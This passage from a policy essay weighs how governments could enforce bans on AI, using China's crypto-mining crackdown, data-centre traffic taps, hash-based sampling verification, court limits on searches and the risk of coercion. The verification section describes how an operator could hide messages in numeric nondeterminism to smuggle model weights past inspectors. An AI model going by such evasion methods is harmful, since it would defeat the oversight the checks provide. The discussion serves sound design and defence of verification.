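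Beijing also didn't use one of the best chokepoints, the supply of mining machines. Chinese law still permits companies to develop, make and sell them. Canaan, the world's second-largest maker, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024, according to Channels TV. China banned the use of the machines but still let anyone buy them, which is almost the opposite of what Plan A and the MIRI draft propose for AI chips.

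The ban was also meant to protect financial stability and save energy, and a government might try much harder to suppress an AI system it thought could threaten its rule. So the case only partly tests what an authoritarian state can do. There is also no direct comparison, because no large democracy has tried to ban mining altogether.

### Blocked websites and restricted chips

China blocks many foreign websites, and people get around the blocks with VPNs, most of which the government has not authorised. The government has relied heavily on companies to restrict these VPNs. In 2017, for example, Apple removed many VPN apps from its Chinese app store.

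A field experiment suggests that these restrictions work mainly because most people don't try to get around them. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half didn't use it, and free access alone did not lead students to read politically sensitive news. After the researchers temporarily encouraged them to read foreign news, many kept reading it.

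If people responded similarly to a ban on open models, most would use whatever legal AI was convenient, and a determined minority would find the banned models. Such partial compliance could be enough for censorship, which works if most of the public never sees the material. It would also be enough for a ban meant to keep agents out of ordinary work, but not for one that had to stop every dangerous user. Inconvenience would have much the same effect in a democracy, without monitoring users.

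The trade in American AI chips is weaker evidence. Dealers in China have sold smuggled chips openly, but the United States imposed the export ban, and Beijing had no reason to enforce it when the trade helped China's own laboratories. These sales are therefore little evidence of how the Chinese government would enforce a ban of its own.

### Why enforcement slips

Local officials have to carry out Beijing's orders, often against their own interests. In 2021, while Inner Mongolia was closing its cryptocurrency mines, Sichuan had more rainy-season hydropower than it could use and reportedly told miners they could stay until September. By 2025 some indebted local governments had built too many data centres, and a source at a mining-machine maker told Reuters that the resulting surplus of electricity and computing power had helped mining recover. Lee expected the miners with the best connections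 to local officials to be able to stay.

Officials can also deceive their superiors. *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes* (Shen, 2023) reports that Xiao Yi, the Communist Party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, supported cryptocurrency mining companies from 2017 to 2021 and hid mining that used a tenth of the city's electricity. State television said he had helped one company pose as a big data and cloud computing business and told it to "put up a performance" when other officials came to inspect. A court sentenced him to life in prison for abusing his power and taking about 125 million yuan ($17 million) in bribes. The scheme had lasted for years in a state with some of the world's most extensive surveillance, though the sentence may have frightened other officials.

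An official who wanted to hide illegal AI work could use the same disguise more easily, since the building really would be a data centre.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes how such incentives corrupt the information that a surveillance system produces. Local officials suppress alerts and report fewer incidents when leaders demand stability, and exaggerate threats to look busy when leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software also have reasons to overstate its accuracy. If Beijing judged cities under an AI ban by the number of illegal sites they found, some would report harmless sites.

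The article's main argument concerns the "autocrat's calibration dilemma." Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising an alarm. With a low threshold, the system flags many innocent people, who may then turn against the government, while a high one lets real threats escape. Better software reduces both kinds of error, but officials still have to decide how much of one to accept in order to reduce the other.

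The dilemma is worst when officials are looking for something rare. Suppose a system scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and classifies each person correctly 99% of the time. It will probably flag all ten, but also about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be correct.

China has roughly 500 million households. If one in 10,000 ran a banned agent, an equally accurate system would find about 49,500 of the 50,000 offenders and wrongly flag five million other homes. The police could search every flagged home, at great expense, or ignore most of the alarms. If one household in 50 broke the rule, most alarms would be correct, but the police would face about ten million real offenders.

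This argument is limited because the article is about predicting who will cause political trouble, and it accepts that AI is good at recognising a person whom the police already suspect. Someone who runs a forbidden model has already broken the ban and may have left physical evidence. But officials who search for unusual electricity use face a similar choice about what level of use should attract attention. Lee deliberately stays below that level. If officials lowered it, they would flag him along with many workshops and families with electric heating.

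Chinese officials have sometimes gone from one extreme to the other, which the article calls "threshold whiplash". During the covid pandemic, a phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code that determined where they could go. The app wrongly confined some people, who had no effective way to appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. After protests in several cities that November, Beijing abruptly relaxed its covid rules. Lee saw something similar in business regulation, where officials begin with a blanket ban and loosen it later. AI developers who expected this might wait for a ban to be loosened.

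### What democracies have instead

Democracies also supervise some companies badly, as the United States did with TD Bank and Boeing. But a democracy has more people who can expose a failure without permission from those responsible for it.

An engineer who discovers an illegal training run at an American laboratory can tell a regulator, a journalist, a member of Congress or a lawyer. If one of them ignores the report, another may act. China also encourages informants, and the city of Baotou asked people to report mines disguised as data centres. But a Fuzhou resident who reported the hidden mine there might well have been telling officials who worked for Xiao.

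Journalists can investigate what officials haven't, as Reuters did when it uncovered Shenzhen University's use of restricted chips. Chinese state television also exposed Xiao, but only after the party had expelled him.

Courts slow enforcement because they let companies challenge orders, but they also make officials produce evidence, which should catch some mistaken accusations. Large companies generally obey a final court order, since the court can fine them and seize their assets. Victims can also sue, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on a government that may be friendly with the company.

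Democracies have jurisdiction over most of the supply chain and most of the frontier laboratories, but they have not used much of this power. Risse argues that the United States has the world's greatest concentration of AI development but has largely failed to govern it, partly because corporate lobbying has blocked federal laws on privacy and online platforms for more than two decades. In his view, the European Union is more committed to protecting rights but controls little of the technology. China has both the technology and the practical ability to enforce rules on its companies.

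Authoritarian and democratic states probably both have enough power to enforce a ban at the few companies that can train a frontier model. China could send inspectors to Alibaba, and the United States could send them to OpenAI, without monitoring anyone's home. China could probably act faster, while the United States would be more likely to hear from outsiders if its inspectors missed something.

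### When the government itself is the offender

These democratic strengths work best against companies. Lawsuits and court orders do almost nothing to stop a foreign government's secret AI programme, because that government can ignore them. They are also weak against a democracy's own secret programme, since governments can claim immunity from lawsuits and withhold classified evidence from courts.

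Whistleblowers and journalists sometimes succeed against governments, though often late and at great personal risk. The National Security Agency had collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years before Edward Snowden gave journalists documents about the program in 2013. Prosecutors then charged him with espionage.

Control over suppliers is more useful against a foreign programme than against a government's own. A secret foreign laboratory still needs chips, but the officials who supervise the suppliers could order them to deliver chips quietly to their own government's programme.

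An authoritarian government can hide a banned programme more easily because it has no free press to expose it. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons and secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned much of what they knew about its scale from scientists who began defecting in 1989. Such secrecy helps a state break an international ban, which is different from enforcing a ban on its own people.

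A state can also ban something for everyone except itself. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on cryptocurrency mining in May 2026, yet its estimated hashrate rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s between the second and third quarters. Philpot quotes a specialist on the country who says the state does most of the mining there and the crackdown targets private miners who use the residential grid.

### Private use at home

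The claim that authoritarian states enforce bans better is strongest when someone runs an existing model on a home computer. Little outside the house is likely to reveal this, and a democracy would normally need grounds for suspicion before searching the house.

A surveillance state could require scanning software on every computer. Jingwang Weishi, an app that police made many people in Xinjiang install, calculated digital fingerprints of the files on a phone and compared them with a list of forbidden files. A similar program could look for the weights of known open models. Altered weights would no longer match, so the program would also have to look for signs such as very large files or software that runs models. It would then raise false alarms about people with video collections or permitted models. Some users would avoid the scan by keeping a second computer offline. Still, the state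 would catch or deter many more people than a country that didn't search.

Authoritarian states' advantage in enforcing bans may be smaller than it looks. In 2019 China limited people under 18 to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days and relied on game companies to enforce the rule. David Zendle and colleagues studied billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence of an overall fall in heavy gaming (*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, 2023). Their data didn't show players' ages, so they could have missed an effect on children. China also tightened the limits in 2021.

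How much the authoritarian advantage matters depends on the harm home users could do. Suppose a million people in a country run forbidden agents, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 10% a year. If surveillance and harsh penalties cut the number of users to 100,000, that chance would fall to about 1%. This would be a large benefit, and anyone who thinks home agents are this dangerous has to take the authoritarian advantage seriously.

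The benefit would be incomplete, however, because a home user can attack computers anywhere in the world. If China, with about a sixth of the world's people, eliminated home agents entirely, its hospitals and power stations would still be exposed to users in other countries. Surveillance would remove the danger only if nearly every state searched its people's computers. Stopping developers from publishing such a model would protect all these countries at once, if governments acted before its release.

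If the main danger comes instead from new frontier models, or from companies that run thousands of agents, surveillance of homes adds very little safety. A student whose agent sorts her email does almost none of the harm the ban is meant to prevent, so catching her does not make the state much safer.

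## Would these controls become surveillance or a tool of coercion?

A government could learn a great deal about people without searching their homes if it could read what they asked an AI. Critics say Plan A would make this easy because it would gather most AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor. Even without reading people's conversations, governments could misuse a chokepoint by threatening to cut off their access.

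### Who could read the traffic under Plan A?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A would let governments read almost anything that passes through AI. Inspectors would use optical taps to copy the light travelling through a fibre, and the copied traffic would be readable text. Plan A also expects most of the economy to run on AI. People starting a business, designing a product or running for office would therefore get advice from a model in a monitored data centre, with no new open-weight model to use instead. The essay compares this to giving the government access to every file on your computer.

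Plan A offers some privacy through zero data retention, which means that a company doesn't store its users' requests. But according to the essay, the plan limits how much computing can run under this rule worldwide:

| Privacy rule | Worldwide cap, in H100-equivalents | Share of the three caps combined |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed zero data retention | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% |
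| No zero data retention | 100 billion | 99.9% |

"Probabilistic" presumably means that the system would keep a random share of conversations and delete the others.

These figures are the critic's. One of the plan's authors at the AI Futures Project replied to the essay without disputing them and said the plan would still work with much more computing under zero data retention. A column by the Japanese company Timewell says the authors were still updating the plan's supplements in late September 2026, so the caps may have changed.

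The percentages exaggerate the problem, because the ceiling of 100 billion is about 4,500 times the world's total at the end of 2025. The output of 100,000 chips is a more useful measure. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each chip in a busy cluster produces 2,000 tokens a second, with a token averaging about three-quarters of a word. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 17 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 1,600 words for each person in the world. That would be enough for everyone to have a short private conversation every day, but an agent that works for hours can use millions of tokens, so very few people could have a private agent.

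The essay also argues that nothing would make governments respect the privacy rule. Plan A has elaborate measures to keep the United States and China from leaving the deal, but no comparable measures to make either delete data. A commenter generalised the point, arguing that for any plan that spreads power widely, a similar plan would give more power to the people carrying it out, and they would rationally choose that one.

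The author replied that this argument applies to every plan, and that surveillance would be worse without Plan A because power over AI would be more concentrated and less visible to the public. That is a fair comparison with an unregulated race, but it doesn't answer the complaint about enforcement. The critic has the stronger argument here, because once taps were copying readable text, a government could easily abandon the privacy rule.

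In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander points out that banks already know who sold him a $9.99 sandwich and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. He finds it bizarre to accept this and then object to keeping chips in secure data centres. His comparison works well for registering and inspecting chips. It works less well for the taps, which his list of Plan A's rules leaves out, because a record of a purchase reveals much less than the text of a long conversation.

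### Would the state gain new powers?

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier's broader objection that many people in the West underestimate authoritarianism, and that past horrors depended more often on the machinery of the state than on commerce. Network taps and the ability to shut down 90% of training compute would add to that machinery. In his view, the plan's checks would catch a country that broke the deal but wouldn't prevent a government from abusing its new powers.

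Plan A argues that the American government can already see what is happening in data centres if it wants to, and that the president can block a model's release with export controls or "hijack" a company using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which companies must give priority to defence orders. It argues that taps would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what Washington can see already. One author conceded that the plan would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a real downside for anyone who expects them to behave badly.

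A commenter replied that a government uses up political capital when it exercises the existing powers, and may lose in court. This seems right. The order that forced Claude Fable 5 offline, for example, became public and soon led to a lawsuit. An official with access to a working tap might not need to do anything that outsiders would notice. The authors also overstate what the Defense Production Act clearly allows, since putting defence orders first is very different from taking over a laboratory.

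The argument about transparency is stronger where it concerns training. If companies had to publish their training code, they or a government would find it harder to secretly train a model to serve one leader. But publishing training code doesn't require copying users' conversations, so a government could adopt one measure without the other.

### Checking a data centre without reading everything

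Inspectors may be able to verify what a data centre does while reading very little of its traffic. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a way to do this between two countries that don't trust each other. The method relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from pieces of data. Changing one letter of the data changes the hash completely, and working backwards from a hash to a long piece of data is practically impossible.

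If Chinese inspectors were checking an American data centre, the system would work like this:

1. A customer's request enters the data centre and the model's answer leaves. A tap on the cable calculates hashes of this traffic and everything else that crosses the boundary.
2. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A splitter gives the American operator a copy of the same signal, so the operator can check that nothing else has leaked.
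3. The operator keeps the original data.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The operator loads the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside the data centre, which recalculate the hashes to confirm that nobody has altered it.
5. These computers run the declared model again with the same input and settings. If the answer is different, the chips may have been doing something else.
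6. Software checks whether the work was allowed, for example whether it used an approved model and was inference rather than training.
7. Each country has its own computers in the sealed group, and a result leaves only if they agree. Normally it would show only which samples had passed.

Checking a small random sample of records can be enough to detect forbidden work. If one record in a thousand comes from such work, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one of those records. The calculation is the same whether the data centre handles a million requests a day or a billion, so the software would never open most conversations.

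Sampling works well for a ban on secret training, because a large training run would affect many records, but much less well for a ban on agents. If only one record in a million came from a forbidden agent, the software would have to check about three million records to have the same 95% chance of finding one. A government that wanted to catch individual users would be tempted to screen every record.

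The system also protects Americans from China better than it protects them from their own government. Cankaya assumes that in the worst case a data centre's operator is working with its own government, and the operator holds all the original data. To pass later checks, the operator must keep that data for as long as the agreement requires, which rules out zero data retention. Cankaya wants inspectors to search old records with new software, since a cheat can't know what future software will look for. But a future government could search the same archive for its critics.

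### What is ready?

Many of the tap's parts already exist. Financial regulators and military networks use similar equipment to copy, clean or hash traffic, and researchers have built devices that remove hidden messages from connections carrying 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of the complete tap in a few months. So far they have only a design and a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. They want security specialists to try to break it.

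Running the work again is harder. A model can give slightly different answers to the same question because chips round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition. If inspectors tolerated these differences, a dishonest operator could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information. A cluster of 200,000 chips could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This problem may be solvable, since DeepSeek has published software that makes its model's results exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

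The taps also work only if there is no other way to get data out of the building. Guards would have to monitor everyone who entered, and sensors would have to detect hidden radio signals. This would be close surveillance of data-centre staff, but it wouldn't affect the public.

A mismatch could come from a fault or from cheating, and Cankaya says the two countries would need to agree on how to investigate it. Each step of an investigation would probably reveal more data, so frequent false alarms would weaken the privacy protection. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the sealed computers. They show mathematically that a computer ran a particular program without revealing the data, but they currently take far more computing than the work they check.

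Even if these controls worked, some AI would remain out of their reach. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

### What would courts allow?

*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes the critic Ramez Naam, who thinks the plan violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. The essay replies that American governments already violate that spirit more seriously and for worse reasons. That may be true, but it doesn't give a court a reason to accept another violation.

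American officials normally need a warrant to search a business that doesn't consent. The Supreme Court makes an exception for closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a yard that dismantled cars, it set three conditions for inspections without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, the inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work, and the law must tell owners what to expect and limit when, where and what officials inspect.

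The exception for closely regulated industries is narrow. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car-dismantling yards. It refused to add hotels and struck down a rule that made them show their guest registers to police on demand, with no chance to object first. A government could argue that a data centre able to train a dangerous model is more like a gun dealer than a hotel. If that argument failed, the government could ask a judge for an administrative warrant, which requires a reasonable plan of inspection but no suspicion of a particular owner. Inspectors could therefore probably count chips either way, but reading customers' requests would be much harder to justify.

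Americans generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business. The Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. It limited the rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) by requiring a warrant for a week of a phone's location records. A cloud company's record of rented chips looks much like a bank record, but a conversation with an AI looks more like an email. In 2010, a federal appeals court required a warrant for the contents of emails held by a provider.

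Agencies can get around some of these limits by buying data. Scott (2026), in *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, warns that the American government wants to use AI to analyse information about Americans that it obtained without a warrant, either by buying it from data brokers or by collecting it while spying on foreigners. A rule against seizing records of AI use would achieve little if agencies could buy those records from companies.

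Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, would limit chips to reporting a few facts, such as whether a training run had exceeded a compute limit. They would also allow snapshots of a model's weights. This is a much bigger demand, because the weights are a laboratory's most valuable secret. They expect companies to resist, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI found another way in before the court heard the case, so it never settled how far the government can go in forcing a company to help.

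In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than the ideas in it. A ban on publishing model weights might survive for the same reason, since people use weights to run a model, not to learn what its developers think. The MIRI draft's restrictions on algorithmic research would be harder to defend if they stopped scientists from sharing their findings with one another.

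Plan A would force companies to publish their research, and they might demand compensation for lost trade secrets. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* notes that courts decide property and constitutional claims and that a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. These obstacles would slow the plan down, but they are also some of the checks that Krier wants.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who had contacted whom and when, but not what they said. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court said governments could require such general retention only in response to a serious threat to national security, for a limited time and subject to independent review, though it has been more lenient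 about internet addresses.

Cankaya's system would make operators store the content of conversations, so it would probably break these rules unless a government could prove such a threat. An AI company might not count as a communications provider, but its users still have the same basic rights to privacy and data protection. The Court mainly objected to keeping everyone's data indiscriminately, so a register of chips, or of customers who rent thousands of them, would be much easier to defend.

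### Coercion that needs no surveillance

The power to deny access, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, doesn't depend on the power to gather information, which they call the panopticon effect. An official who wants to hurt a business may only need to frighten its suppliers.

In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which investigated banks that handled payments for fraudulent merchants, and subpoenaed more than 50 banks and payment companies. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many banks, had published a list of merchants it associated with higher risk, which put legal businesses, including payday lenders and gun sellers, next to Ponzi schemes. Payday lenders complained that banks were closing their accounts, and a bank had little reason to challenge its supervisor over one small customer.

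The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department ended the operation in 2017. In 2015 the FDIC's inspector general found that some officials disliked payday lending and had pressed banks to stop serving payday lenders, but found no evidence that the agency had used the list to target banks. The evidence of coercion is therefore fairly strong for payday lenders and much weaker for gun sellers.

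A licensed cloud company would be in the same position as those banks. If an official hinted that a newspaper critical of the government was a "high-risk" customer, the company might close the newspaper's account to protect its licence. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials can't threaten the companies they regulate to punish or suppress someone else's speech. But the newspaper would have to learn about the hint before it could sue, and the company would have good reason to keep quiet.

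The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic was more open. In early 2026 the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Scott cites a New York Times report that the talks collapsed after the company insisted on safeguards against such surveillance. The department argued that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military uses a lawful tool.

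In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. He also said that military contractors could no longer do business with it. Taken literally, that rule would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which supply most of its chips and also work for the military. The formal designation in March was narrower. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures because they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

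The department was entitled to buy from someone else if it disliked Anthropic's terms, but trying to stop other companies from trading with Anthropic was coercion. One of the terms in dispute was a limit on surveillance. The government did this without any power to license AI. If Anthropic had needed a licence to train its next model, the threat would have been much harder to resist.

Plan A could also let states coerce each other, because the United States and China would each be able to halt the other's chips. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, prefers a switch that shuts down everyone's computing to one that lets its owner cut off selected opponents, according to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. A general shutdown would also hurt the country that triggered it, so it would be less useful for bullying. But the harm might be unequal, and the critic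 in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that China might gain from a shutdown if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's.

He also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before either side uses the switch. In one scene, the two presidents disagree about a new training method and "bargain and threaten" until they agree to ban it. The plan's author replied that even this would be better than the present situation and invited better proposals. The critic seems right that both governments would want rules for such disputes before they accepted the switch.

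### What laboratories already read

AI companies started monitoring conversations without any chip regulation requiring them to. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it sends conversations to human reviewers if a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else. The reviewers can ban the user and can tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

Alexander discusses a shooting that killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier over posts about gun violence. According to the reports he quotes, about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided the posts didn't show a credible or imminent plan. So a private company had read the messages and decided by its own standard whether to tell the police. The case is a reason to question that standard, but one case can't show how often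 such monitoring prevents violence or how many harmless people it exposes.

Alexander argues that Plan A would end this monitoring, because it calls for zero data retention in consumer AI. If the critic's figures are right, that guarantee would cover only a small amount of computing. Zero data retention would also prevent reviewers from looking back over months of messages, although automatic filters could still block a dangerous request when it arrived.

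Courts can also get access to stored conversations. In May 2025 a federal court hearing the New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats, including ones users had deleted. The order stopped applying to new chats that September. According to OpenAI, it never affected business customers with zero-retention agreements, because the company didn't keep their data.

A ban on agents could turn this voluntary monitoring into a legal duty. The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a company that searches its own systems for its own reasons, but it can apply when the government requires the search. Federal law avoids this problem by requiring online companies to report images of child sexual abuse that they find, without requiring them to look for any. An AI law could similarly require a laboratory to report a forbidden agent it discovered, but not to read every conversation in search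 of one.

### Safeguards

The most effective safeguard is a ban that inspectors can enforce by counting chips or measuring computing use. If a ban depended on what people ask their AI agents to do, somebody would have to read those requests, whatever privacy rules the law contained.

If inspectors do need samples of traffic, they could choose them within a day and let the operator delete everything else. Taking 3,000 samples from a billion daily requests would mean keeping three in every million. Inspectors would lose the ability to search old records for newly discovered tricks, which matters if the other country is good at cheating. A domestic regulator could probably manage without that ability, because it can also question staff and seize equipment.

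The law should also restrict how officials use what they see. American census officials may not share people's individual answers, even with the police. But Congress suspended that protection in 1942, and the Census Bureau then helped the government locate Japanese Americans for internment. Because legal protections can be suspended, deleting data is safer than relying on rules against its misuse.

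To guard against coercion, every order to cut off a customer should be in writing, cite a specific law and give reasons. The customer should receive a copy and be able to appeal quickly. A company should face no penalty for ignoring an informal request. Emergency orders could take effect immediately but would expire within days unless a judge approved them. The licensing agency should be independent of the police and of any department that buys AI, so that a general who disliked a contract couldn't threaten the supplier's licence.

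Taps and switches could remain in place after the treaty that justified them collapses. The law that authorises them should therefore have an expiry date and require their physical removal.

Somebody would still have to check that operators delete what they should. A treaty could give this job to the foreign inspectors who would already be visiting the data centres, but they would have little reason to protect another country's citizens, and both governments might prefer to drop the rule. A democracy would need to use auditors who report to its courts or legislature and can publish what they find.
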